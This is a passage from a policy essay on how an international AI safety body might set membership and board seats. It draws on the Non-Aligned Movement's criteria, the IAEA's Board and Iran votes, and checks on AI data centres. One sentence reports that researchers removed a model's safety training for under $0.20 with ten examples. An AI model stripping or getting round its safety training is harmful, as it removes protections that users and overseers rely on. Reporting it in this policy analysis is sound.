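None of this would bring American and Chinese data centres under inspection. The smaller states could host talks on an inspection agreement and offer a draft text, but if either power refused, they could do little more than exclude it from their own meetings.

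## Non-alignment as a rule of membership

The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961 by governments that wanted to stay out of the Cold War blocs, made membership depend on a state's alliances. ASEAN, by contrast, lets outside powers keep their alliances as long as they sign its treaty on good conduct. An AI safety body could follow the Non-Aligned Movement by admitting only states that have not tied their AI supply to the United States or China.

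### From Bandung to Belgrade

The Non-Aligned Movement traces its origin to a 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where leaders of 29 Asian and African states discussed colonialism and pressure from the major powers. The organisers invited countries by region, so Pakistan, Turkey and the Philippines attended although they were US allies, as did China, then a Soviet ally.

The organisers of the Non-Aligned Movement's first summit, held in Belgrade in September 1961, wanted to base invitations on shared principles. They met in Cairo that June to agree on five criteria. The South African government's *The Non-Aligned Movement* (2001) lists the criteria.

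| Criterion | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| An independent policy based on coexistence and non-alignment, or a trend towards one | Speeches and votes, which observers can read differently |
| Consistent support for national independence movements | Votes, money and diplomatic recognition, all matters of degree |
| No membership of a multilateral military alliance that arose from great-power conflict | The alliance's list of members |
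| No bilateral military agreement with a great power, and no regional defence pact, made deliberately for such a conflict | The text, if it is public, but not the intention |
| No military bases granted to a foreign power for such a conflict | The presence of foreign troops, but not the reason for it |

The ban on multilateral alliances was the easiest to apply, because the membership of NATO and the Warsaw Pact was public. Pakistan and Iran belonged to CENTO, a Western-backed alliance, until it broke up in 1979, and the movement admitted both that year. Fidel Castro linked their admission to CENTO's breakup when he welcomed them, in a speech that the UN General Assembly (1979) circulated with the summit's documents.

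The rules on bilateral agreements and bases were much looser. They applied only to arrangements made "in the context of great-power conflicts", so a government could keep a treaty or a base by giving another reason for it. A stricter rule would have caused immediate trouble over Cyprus, which attended the Belgrade conference although Britain had kept two bases on the island when it became independent the year before.

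The delegates in Cairo also disagreed about the purpose of non-alignment. According to the Albanian ambassador's account, in the Wilson Center's *Report on the meeting between Delo Balili, the Albanian ambassador to Cairo* (1961), India, Yugoslavia, Burma and others wanted to keep anti-imperialist rhetoric out of the conference, while Cuba, Ghana, Guinea and Mali wanted to include it. During the meeting, Raúl Roa, the head of the Cuban delegation, invited the socialist countries' diplomats to lunch and described this split, so the socialist bloc had a friendly informant inside the movement before its first summit.

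### India's treaty and Cuba's brigade

India, a founding member, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in August 1971, as war with Pakistan approached and Washington was opening relations with Beijing. Under the *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Co-operation* (1971, text in "The World and Japan" Database), each side promised to join no military alliance against the other, to give no help to anyone fighting the other, and to accept no obligation incompatible with the treaty. If either was attacked or threatened, the two would consult immediately and take "appropriate effective measures". In the same treaty, the Soviet Union declared its respect for India's non-alignment.

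In *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Co-operation* (1971), the Indian government told the Parliament of India that non-alignment was "a dynamic policy" which could adapt to a changing world. The Indian liberal politician Masani, in *Is India a Soviet Ally*, replied that the treaty's articles on consultation and incompatible obligations amounted to a defensive military alliance. Masani overstated the case a little, since the treaty obliged the parties to consult but not to fight. But it was an agreement with a great power about military threats, made in large part because of great-power rivalry. A strict reader of the Cairo criteria would have found India in breach. The Non-Aligned Movement took no action against India, which hosted its summit in 1983.

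Cuba's case was harder to defend. In August 1979, days before Cuba hosted the movement's sixth summit, American officials announced that a Soviet brigade of about 3,000 soldiers was stationed there. On 1 September Raúl Castro went to the Soviet embassy to agree on a reply, according to the ambassador's record, *Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Vorotnikov, Memorandum of Conversation with Raul Castro* (1979). Cuba proposed to say that the unit was a training centre and had been there for 17 years. That dates it to 1962, the year of the missile crisis, an especially clear case of great-power conflict.

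The movement applied its criteria to applicants but hardly at all to members. Cuba had joined in 1961, before the brigade arrived, and never had to qualify again, while Pakistan could not join until its alliance collapsed. India's Ministry of External Affairs, in *Members and other Participants of NAM Movement*, still gives the 1961 criteria, followed by a list of 120 current members. They include the Philippines and Thailand, both US treaty allies, and Belarus, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance.

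The movement's working rules have become vaguer about alliances. The admission section that the Non-Aligned Movement (1996) agreed in Cartagena, Colombia, relies on ten principles from Bandung and omits the specific tests for alliances and bases. It adds "solidarity with the Movement", which members judge by an applicant's support for the movement's proposals. Any member can hold up an application by objecting, but the rules have no procedure for removing a member.

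### Capture from within: Havana, 1979

Capture here means that an outside power gets control of a body's positions through one or more of its members. Many members feared this when Cuba's turn came to host the summit and then lead the movement for three years. Castro had long argued that the Soviet bloc was the movement's natural ally. When he promoted the idea at the 1973 Algiers summit, Libya's leader walked out and Prince Sihanouk of Cambodia interrupted him, according to the CIA's *Latin America Review* (1979). NZPA-Reuter's *Cuba’s non-aligned status argued at summit* reported that Egypt asked the movement in July 1978 to relocate the summit from Havana because Cuba had Soviet-backed forces in Angola and Ethiopia.

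The Carter administration also tried to use the Non-Aligned Movement. In 1977 and 1978 it sought to mobilise the movement's members to press Cuba to leave Africa, but the attempt failed (Basosi, 2023).

Alburquerque and Coloma, who studied Cuban foreign ministry papers, found that Cuba coordinated closely with Moscow inside the movement, took up Soviet positions and received directives, although Castro told the summit that nobody had ever dictated Cuba's role there. They also found that both governments were pursuing their own interests, so Cuba was probably more of a willing partner than a puppet. For the other members, the effect on the movement's texts could be much the same either way.

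As host, Cuba wrote the first draft of the summit's declaration. The movement's version of consensus made writing the draft more valuable than it would have been in ASEAN. Members can register a reservation, which then appears in a footnote and an annex, but reservations "cannot block or veto a consensus". This stops one member from blocking a joint statement, as Cambodia did at ASEAN's meeting in 2012. It also lets a skilful chair leave contested words in the main text and move the objections to the back.

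Cuba got a summit that tilted towards Moscow. Foreign Policy's *Why Nonalignment Is Dead and Won’t Return* states that the summit declared the Soviet Union the developing world's "natural ally". The part of the declaration that defines non-alignment does not use the phrase. It repeats the 1961 criteria, rejects "great-Power and bloc policies", and acknowledges help from "democratic and progressive States", which Soviet diplomats could read as praise for their country. The Harvard Crimson's *Non-Aligned Nations Meet, Condemn Mid-East Treaty* called the final text sharply critical of the United States, but reported that many leaders had shunned Cuba's attempts to associate them with Moscow. The summit also left Cambodia's seat empty, which suited Vietnam and its Soviet ally better than seating the government that Vietnam had overthrown.

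Less than four months later the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, a member of the movement. On 14 January 1980 the General Assembly voted 104 to 18, with 18 abstentions, to deplore the intervention, according to the UN General Assembly's *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (1980). Non-aligned and other developing states voted 78 to 9 in favour, with 28 abstaining or absent, by the count in History's *United Nations vote deplores Soviet intervention in Afghanistan*. Cuba voted against. It had just given up its candidacy for a Security Council seat after more than 150 ballots, a failure that The Christian Science Monitor's *Anti-Soviet shift a key UN trend* (1980) blamed on the invasion.

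So Cuba had influenced the members' joint statements but did not control their individual votes. Dependence on Soviet weapons probably affected votes more than Cuba's chairmanship did. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN vote on Afghanistan*, India tried to draft a softer resolution that would not single out Moscow, with half-hearted support from a few other countries that relied on Soviet arms. India dropped it when Pakistan, Bangladesh and others objected.

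The Cairo criteria could not have prevented any of this, because they dealt with a state's treaties and bases, and the trouble in Havana came from who did the drafting. An AI safety body that admitted only strictly non-aligned states would still need rules about drafting, funding and how long one government can hold the chair.

### What the members gained

The movement's greatest asset was its votes. Its members came to make up most of the General Assembly, and from 1964 many also worked through the Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries that focuses on trade and development. Security in Context's *The Global South and the Russia Ukraine War* notes that the two groups overlap heavily in membership and ideas.

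On trade, the Group of 77 won a limited concession. In 1968 the rich countries accepted the principle of charging lower tariffs on poorer countries' exports, and in 1971 they waived the world trade rules that prevented this. Each rich country could still choose which products to cover and could withdraw the benefit. Both groups also supported the campaign for a New International Economic Order. They had enough votes to pass a General Assembly declaration in 1974, but only the rich countries could open their markets, and few of the changes it demanded followed.

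The record on disarmament is more encouraging for designing an AI body. At the request of non-aligned states, the General Assembly held a special session on disarmament in 1978. The session reorganised the main negotiating forum in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union had chaired jointly, so that the chair rotated among all the members. France and China, which had stayed away while the two superpowers ran the forum, took their seats within two years.

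The non-aligned states' shared positions did not bind individual members. The Havana declaration called for general and complete disarmament "under effective international control", yet India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The members also acted together on the IAEA's Board and in the talks on a nuclear test ban, where they had seats and texts to bargain over.

### Why it built so little

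The Non-Aligned Movement has no constitution or permanent secretariat because, according to its *History of NAM*, its founders wanted to avoid the bureaucracy of a formal organisation. Many of them had also only recently won independence and were wary of any authority above their own governments. A headquarters with a budget and a treaty would have made the movement look like a third bloc, and the UN already gave them a place to meet.

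The Non-Aligned Movement has no permanent secretariat. The country in the chair runs it for three years through its foreign ministry and its mission in New York, and a Coordinating Bureau of all the members meets at the UN. This arrangement is cheap, but it made the movement easier to capture when Cuba was in the chair, because Cuba supplied the staff as well as the chairman.

The movement was also poorly equipped to handle quarrels among its members. At Havana, Sri Lanka circulated a paper on a commission to settle border disputes, and the summit recommended it for "serious and careful consideration". The next summit was due in Baghdad in 1982, but by then Iraq and Iran, both members, were at war, and the meeting moved to New Delhi.

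A body that tests AI models needs laboratories, inspectors and a permanent staff, which a body that only coordinates votes can do without. A testing body could therefore borrow the Non-Aligned Movement's membership rule, but it would have to build the rest of its organization from scratch.

### Calls for digital non-alignment

The Non-Aligned Movement's clearest position on AI concerns weapons. In 2018 Venezuela, speaking for the movement at UN talks in Geneva, called for a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The UN's new panel and dialogue cannot address this because they exclude military AI. The Group of 77 has been more prominent than the movement on civilian AI, and in February 2026 it demanded a fair part in shaping the rules.

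Individual governments still use the language of non-alignment. In November 2026, Malaysia's prime minister said the country would keep its non-aligned policy because every state has the right to choose its own direction (Fitri Nizam, 2026, *Malaysia kekal ambil sikap berkecuali*).

Outside government, several writers want to extend non-alignment to technology. UDLAP's *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement* warns that a country can be politically neutral while its hospitals, banks and public services all run on one foreign system. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues that only the United States and China can hope to control every stage of AI production, and that other countries should build a shared global system from models that anyone may use, study, modify and pass on. This would make it easier to leave a supplier, but it would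 not provide the chips, which open models need as much as closed ones do.

Others propose a coalition of middle powers, following Mark Carney's speech at Davos. Emerson (2026), in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, wants the European Union to play a major part in it and describes its members as democratic and like-minded. This membership rule selects countries by political system rather than non-alignment, and would leave out Vietnam and the UAE.

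Critics doubt that such a coalition would hold together. In *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, Dye (2026) argues that the Non-Aligned Movement rested on shared interests and a shared experience of colonial rule, whereas a coalition today would combine former colonies and former colonisers. The two groups disagree about Russia and about whether binding treaties protect a state or trap it. Dye expects specific partnerships to do better and doubts the coalition could agree on rules for AI. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* likewise describes overlapping interests but not a movement.

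Money is another obstacle. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* forecasts that five American companies will spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, a sum no group of middle powers could match. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also prefers small groups with complementary strengths to pursuing full independence.

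These objections are strong against building a rival AI industry but weaker against a safety body, which costs far less and does not need its members to agree about Russia. The body would still have to decide which countries qualify as non-aligned.

### A trial rule for AI

A modern version of the Cairo criteria might have three conditions:

1. The state has no agreement that obliges it to take AI chips, cloud services or models from one great power's suppliers only, or to keep another's out.
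2. The state has no agreement that obliges it to deny AI technology to a third country at a great power's request.
3. The state publishes its agreements on AI supply and export controls, so that others can check.

The rule leaves out the phrase about great-power conflict because members could use it to excuse almost anything. But the rule needs an exception for conditions attached to purchased goods. American law restricts the resale of advanced chips wherever they go, so nearly every country that buys them has companies under some duty not to pass them on. Without the exception, the rule would exclude almost every country with a large data centre.

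India, Malaysia and the UAE all belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and they fare very differently under this rule.

India would probably meet the rule. It has signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations, but neither is legally binding. It also has an AI partnership with the United States, which the Atlantic Council says focuses on "pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure. India kept Chinese suppliers out of its 5G trials in 2021, but the rule does not cover this because India made the decision on its own. If the rule counted political declarations as well as binding agreements, it would exclude India, Singapore and every other country in Pax Silica.

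Lawyers could argue over whether Malaysia meets the first condition, even though its chip purchases are more evenly spread than India's. Malaysia has joined WAICO, and its policy has been to buy chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. But its trade agreement with the United States commits it to match certain American import restrictions on third countries, or to agree a timetable for doing so, where the two share a security concern. If Washington restricted imports of Chinese AI chips on security grounds, Malaysia might have to do the same.

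The UAE would probably not qualify. When it agreed to an AI partnership with the United States in May 2025, the White House announced that the UAE had committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The commitment on diversion might fit the exception for purchased goods. The commitment on regulations goes further, and it is unclear from the published summary how far, so the UAE would also have trouble meeting the disclosure condition.

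The rule would therefore work badly as a condition of membership. It would admit India because of the wording of two declarations, leave Malaysia's eligibility to legal interpretation, and exclude the UAE, a host state whose data centres a verification scheme would most need to reach. It would also miss the dependence that worries UDLAP, because a state can buy everything from one supplier without promising to. No such rule could cover the United States and China, whose participation the body needs most.

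The rule would be more useful for choosing who holds office. Any state could join, and all members would publish their AI supply agreements, but only those that met the first two conditions could chair the body or draft its main texts. The UAE could then be a full member and open its data centres to inspectors, while a state with fewer obligations to either power chaired the meeting to decide where the inspectors went.

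## Seats, votes and benefits in the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA has never required its members to be non-aligned. Its members from the start in 1957 included the United States, the Soviet Union, and states outside both blocs, such as India. Members have unequal access to the 35-member Board of Governors, where a few technically advanced states sit almost permanently and the rest take turns. States outside the blocs accepted this partly because they had helped write the rules and partly because membership brought them practical assistance.

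### Writing the Statute

The UN's first attempt to control atomic energy failed. A commission created in 1946 argued about how much inspectors should see until the UN dissolved it in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy as well as guard against military ones. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) reconstructs the negotiations from the agency's archives. The United States held quiet talks with the Soviet Union while drafting a statute with seven friendly governments. It sent the draft to the Soviet Union in July 1955 and to 84 governments in August, and 40 of them sent comments.

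In February 1956 the drafting group grew to twelve members when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined. Eight of the twelve still leaned towards the West, but they no longer drafted the text alone.

The twelve argued longest about the Board. Under the American draft, it would have had 16 members: five leading contributors of technical help and nuclear material, five more from the main producers, and only six elected by the whole membership. Burma feared a monopoly. Belgium, which controlled the Congo's uranium, thought producers were entitled to seats. India's delegate warned that a Board run by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India also proposed dividing the world into eight regions to allocate seats, and the group adopted the idea almost unchanged. The Board grew to 23 members, ten of them elected.

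At the conference that adopted the Statute in New York that autumn, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, raised another objection, which concerned safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not go to weapons. Under the Statute, they cover what the agency supplies and anything else that states ask it to inspect. Bhabha pointed out that a country able to build its own reactors could avoid inspections, while a poorer country that asked for help would have to accept them. An advanced country could even accept help with one project and use what it learned in a second, uninspected one.

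India won some concessions on how much plutonium a state could keep from reactors built with the agency's help, but did not change the basic rule. It signed anyway, and on the first Board it held the seat reserved for the most advanced state in South Asia.

Bhabha's objection also applies to AI. If a safety body inspected only the states that received chips or model access through it, Indonesia might have to open its data centres while the leading American and Chinese developers, who need nothing from the body, kept theirs closed.

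### How Article VI fills the Board

Members have enlarged the Board since 1957, but the method is much the same. Article VI of the IAEA Statute now works in four steps:

1. The outgoing Board designates the ten members with the most advanced atomic technology. Producing source materials, which are mainly uranium and thorium, counts towards this.
2. It looks for any of the eight regions that has none of those ten, and designates the most advanced member there.
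3. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects 20 more by regional quota: five from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from South East Asia and the Pacific and the Far East.
4. It elects two further members to seats that move between regions.

The seats filled in the first two steps are designated, which means states get them for their technical weight and not through a general election. Designated seats last a year, but the Board can renew them indefinitely. Elected members serve two years and must then step down for at least one term. Every member has one vote and none has a veto. Most questions are decided by a simple majority, but the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

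IAEA (2025) lists the 35 board members for 2025–26. Of these, 22 are elected, and the other 13 are Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Brazil, South Africa and Australia are almost certainly the three that hold regional places. Smaller hedging states join by election, as Malaysia did in September 2026 for a term ending in 2028, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026).

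A designated seat has another advantage for a hedging state: because the state holds the seat for its reactors and mines, observers can learn little from it about the state's loyalties.

### Who would be most advanced in AI?

The answer depends on what the body counts. The table below uses the IAEA's regions and applies the first two steps to four possible measures: the AI computing capacity on a state's territory, the capacity of its chip factories, the electricity it generates, and the copper it mines, which data centres need for wiring and power equipment. The table leaves out Taiwan, which would rank near the top for chips, because it could not join as a state.

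The electricity and copper rankings are based on production in about 2024 and are fairly reliable. The compute and chip rankings are estimates, and the last few places in each could easily go to other countries.

| Measure | The ten most advanced | Added for regions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France, Britain, India, UAE, Saudi Arabia | Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Malaysia |
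| Chips | China, South Korea, Japan, United States, Singapore, Germany, Israel, Ireland, France, Italy | Brazil, Russia, India; no clear candidate in Africa |
| Electricity | China, United States, India, Russia, Japan, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, France, Germany | South Africa, Indonesia |
| Copper | Chile, DR Congo, Peru, China, Indonesia, United States, Russia, Australia, Kazakhstan, and Mexico or Zambia | Iran, probably Spain |

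Only the United States, China and Russia appear in every row, and Russia gets two of its four places only as the leading state in Eastern Europe. Whether a hedging state qualifies depends heavily on the measure used. Singapore qualifies through chips, the UAE and Malaysia through compute, and Indonesia through electricity or copper. India has a place on three measures but loses it to Iran on the fourth.

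The chip measure also leaves out the two companies that matter most to the supply chain. TSMC is in Taiwan, and the Netherlands is not on the list because ASML makes chipmaking machines rather than chips.

Even the compute measure can give very different results. By the UN scientific panel's figures, the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of the locations where public cloud companies offer AI chips, with 49 in those two countries and 52 elsewhere. If the body ranked states by computing power, the other eight in the top ten would have small shares, and a single large campus could move a country several places. The one planned for the Indonesian island of Batam might put Indonesia ahead of Malaysia.

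Counting capacity by ownership would change the list again, because foreign companies own or use much of the capacity in host states. Ranking by location suits those states better, but the drawback for hedgers is that the United States could influence who qualified for a seat, because it decides who may import its best chips.

The IAEA's members tried something similar to combining the four measures in one score, but gave up. According to Mayhew, a working group in 1988 tested six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power, uranium production and financial contributions, and concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s a group of experts largely agreed on which criteria should count, but not on how to weight them.

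A simpler solution is to reserve seats by category, as the 1957 Board did. It had separate seats for producers of source materials, which Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal took in turns, and one for a supplier of technical assistance. An AI body could likewise fill four of its ten places by compute, three by chips, two by electricity and one by minerals, skipping any state that already had a seat. These quotas are arbitrary, but negotiators would have to agree on them only once. If Japan and South Korea came third and fourth for compute, the ten would be the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Germany, Israel, India, Russia and Chile. South Africa would then join them for Africa. The members would include the two leaders, American allies and several states that avoid siding with either leader.

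### The Iran votes

The Board prefers to decide by consensus, but when it cannot, members have to vote, and other governments notice how they vote. Its resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme show that the same state's vote can reveal a lot about its alignment on one occasion and very little on another.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
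| 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| 8 June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | China, Russia |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

In September 2005 the Board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, but did not decide when to report it to the UN Security Council. India voted in favour, with the United States. Russia and China abstained, as did Algeria, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam and Yemen. India stood out because most of the states that voted yes were American allies, although Singapore and Ghana also voted yes.

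Two months earlier, the United States had offered India civil nuclear trade, which India had largely gone without since its 1974 nuclear test. In January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi said publicly that Congress would probably drop the agreement if India did not vote against Iran. India's government rejected any link between the vote and the agreement and said it would use its own judgement. The following month it again voted yes, this time to report Iran to the Security Council.

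India voted the same way both times, but its first vote showed far more about where it stood, because Russia, China and Brazil had also switched to yes by the second. The five states that abstained in the second vote were Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa.

By 2022 India had stopped voting with the United States on Iran. The Tribune reported that India withstood Western pressure and abstained, joined only by Pakistan and Libya. Abstaining was easier in June 2025, when the Board again found Iran in non-compliance and ten other members abstained with India: Algeria, Armenia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand. Two more did not vote (Jones, 2025, *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*). The group that abstained is hard to describe as aligned with any one power, since it included both India and Pakistan as well as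 Thailand, a US treaty ally.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The vote did not necessarily cause the attack, but a hedging government might well worry that another country could use its yes vote to justify force.

States continued to change their positions between November 2025 and September 2026. In November, 19 voted in favour of the resolution on Iran and 12 abstained (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In September, 23 voted in favour and 8 abstained (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). The Board had the same members for both votes, so at least four of them changed their votes. The September resolution sent Iran's case to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The meeting was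 closed, but diplomats told reporters the result the same day, so closed meetings would not give hedgers much protection.

Voting yes also had smaller consequences than in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that the IAEA's 2006 report led the Council to make demands of Iran and then impose sanctions. Russia and China, which can veto any Council resolution, condemned the 2026 decision as lacking a legal basis.

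An AI body could spare hedging states some tests of loyalty by holding fewer votes. The sponsors of the September resolution argued, in the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Board has a "mandatory obligation" to report non-compliance. Yet the Board put off the report in June 2025 and again in September, and did not make one that November either. In an AI body, technical staff could automatically send their findings to every member, and the governors would vote only on how to respond. Washington and Beijing might resist giving up control over reporting, but hedging states would no longer have to vote on whether a partner had cheated.

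### Disputes the formula did not settle

The Board itself judges technical advancement, and has sometimes done so for political reasons. South Africa, which had the most advanced nuclear programme in Africa and plenty of uranium, held the designated seat for its region from 1957. In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead, in protest at apartheid, although Egypt's programme was far smaller.

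The Board had good reason to act against South Africa over apartheid, but it did so by misapplying a technical test. It also removed from its seat a state that was secretly developing nuclear weapons. South Africa remained a member of the IAEA, gave up its weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and regained its seat after apartheid ended. An AI charter would be better with an open procedure for suspending a governor, so that political decisions did not have to be presented as technical ones.

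Israel cannot win an elected seat because it belongs to no regional group. The IAEA's groups choose their own members, and Arab states have kept Israel out of the Middle East and South Asia group. Israel could still qualify as one of the ten most advanced members, which are chosen regardless of region, but it never has.

Other states have the same difficulty for less dramatic reasons. According to Mayhew, Kazakhstan circulated a list in 2023 of 17 members without a group, including Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Uzbekistan. Kazakhstan had been trying to join one for 30 years, and succeeded only after announcing in 2025 that it would run for the Far East's elected seat, which the Philippines expected to fill. An AI body could avoid this difficulty by assigning each state to a region when it joins.

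In 1961 the Soviet Union proposed instead that socialist, capitalist and neutral countries each get a third of the Board's seats. This would have guaranteed neutral countries a large share, but every state would have had to say which group it belonged to. Hedging states are much better off when seats are divided by geography, because they don't have to declare their alignment.

African states had a more immediate grievance. The 1957 General Conference elected only one Board member from Africa and the Middle East, although some negotiators believed they had promised two. The understanding was unwritten and had little effect in a secret ballot. In 1961 the Conference voted to enlarge the Board, partly for Africa's benefit, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some governors called second-class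 membership. The enlargement took effect in 1963 and guaranteed the region three seats.

The latest enlargement of the Board, which the General Conference agreed to in 1999, has not taken effect. It would expand the Board from 35 seats to 43, with five more designated seats and three more elected ones. Two thirds of the members must accept the change, but by 2025 only 68 had done so, and growth in membership had raised the number required to 120. The conference must also confirm, by 90 percent of those voting, a list assigning every member to a region, which reopens the dispute over Israel. The share of members the Board has room for has fallen from 38 percent in 1957 to about 19 percent today.

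China, by contrast, got a seat in 1984, the year it joined. The Board agreed without discussion to recommend an extra designated seat, and China took it six years before the amendment formally entered into force. Members can evidently change the Board quickly when they want a particular great power on it. Smaller states would be wise to get their share of seats written into an AI body's founding charter, perhaps with a board that grows automatically with membership, as Spain suggested for the IAEA in 1982.

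Taiwan lost its IAEA membership in 1971, but agency inspectors still visit its nuclear plants under agreements that also involve the United States. China has tolerated this arrangement for decades. An AI body that wanted to track advanced chips would need a similar arrangement with Taiwan.

### Help in return for inspection

A state that joins the IAEA gets a vote and access to technical cooperation, through which the agency trains scientists and supplies equipment for treating cancer, breeding crops, finding groundwater and running reactors. The Statute forbids the agency to attach political or military conditions to this help beyond those in the Statute itself. That rule is valuable to hedging states. The United States could tie its nuclear trade with India to India's vote on Iran because the trade was bilateral, but the IAEA could not lawfully have withheld radiotherapy machines over that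 vote.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made this help part of a larger bargain. It let the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other party promised never to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, though a state can refuse individual inspectors. In return, the treaty recognised a right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised the fullest possible exchange of it. All parties, including the five, also agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

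India refused to sign. The treaty put into law the division Bhabha had complained of, since it does not require the five to open their facilities to inspectors. They later volunteered some of their civil plants for inspection, but the IAEA inspects only a few of these.

Many states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty say its five recognized nuclear-weapon states have not met their obligations. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than 80 percent since the 1980s, but none of the five has disarmed. Supplier countries restrict exports of the most sensitive technology, including equipment for enriching uranium. The IAEA's regular budget covers safeguards, while technical cooperation depends largely on voluntary contributions, so poorer members see that funding to help them is less certain than funding to inspect them. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction,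 which gave a state outside the treaty many of the benefits that members had accepted inspections to get.

These complaints are largely justified, yet nearly every state remains in the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most members never wanted nuclear weapons, and they gain from knowing that their neighbours have none. Almost every government wants more AI, however, so states would be less willing to give up frontier AI permanently while two others kept it.

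An AI agreement should therefore avoid naming a privileged class of states, or setting a cutoff date that creates one. It could base duties on activity, so that anyone training a model above an agreed size would accept the same checks, whether in California, Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi. Inspectors would have little to check in most hedging states at first. The same compulsory budget should fund both the inspections and the benefits for these states, such as help with testing models and securing data centres.

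### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear safeguards work largely by accounting. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh and measure them to check whether any is missing. This method would not detect the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them, leave the original in place and send the copy anywhere. Developers have also published many models for anyone to download, and Gomes reports that one website for sharing models held more than two million by 2025.

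The dangerous step can also be cheap. Researchers cited by Gomes removed a commercial model's safety training for less than $0.20, using ten examples. No inspection system could detect activity that small. An AI body might check the training of the largest models, but it would have far less control over what people did with them afterwards.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, since they are physical, countable and made in few places. Gomes builds on this similarity by proposing checks within the chips themselves, under an institution with a role similar to the IAEA's. But companies use the same chips for chatbots and weather forecasts as for dangerous work, so knowing where chips are reveals little about what they are used for. Chips are also easy to smuggle. American prosecutors broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth in about eight months.

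Any limit on AI would also need frequent revision. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed slowly, whereas the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A threshold that covered only the most powerful systems when diplomats agreed on it could be irrelevant by the time parliaments ratified it. The IAEA's Statute took effect three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, and a treaty requiring inspection of all the nuclear material in most countries followed more than a decade later.

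There is no agreed line between acceptable and forbidden AI. IAEA inspectors can check whether uranium has left a civil programme, but an AI system might do serious harm even if its owner used it exactly as declared. Private companies own most of the leading systems, and inspections would require them to reveal some of their most valuable secrets to foreign inspectors.

The greatest difference is who would be inspected. The IAEA has mostly checked states without nuclear weapons, while Washington and Moscow verified limits on their own arsenals through bilateral treaties. A limit on frontier AI would apply mainly to the United States and China, and the IAEA has never had to inspect its two most powerful members on anything they considered vital to their security.

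## What verification would ask of a state that hosts AI data centres

Some of the computers that American and Chinese developers use are in other countries, and inspectors would have to check those too. Malaysia is a good test case. Companies have invested nearly US$100 billion in its data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Many of the advanced chips there are American, and Chinese companies are among the customers.

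Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed how the United States and China might check on each other. They concluded that verification was probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will, but that most of the technical methods needed years of research. Until those methods were ready, people would need physical access to carry out checks that devices might do later, so an early agreement would be the most intrusive kind for a host state.

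| Method | What it establishes | What the host state has to allow | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many AI chips each owner has, and where | A legal duty on operators to report chips and transfers | Possible now, but no international register exists |
| Location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Chips that answer signals from abroad | Reportedly feasible, but not yet compulsory |
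| Site inspection | That registered chips are in the building | Entry at short notice, and cameras | Possible now |
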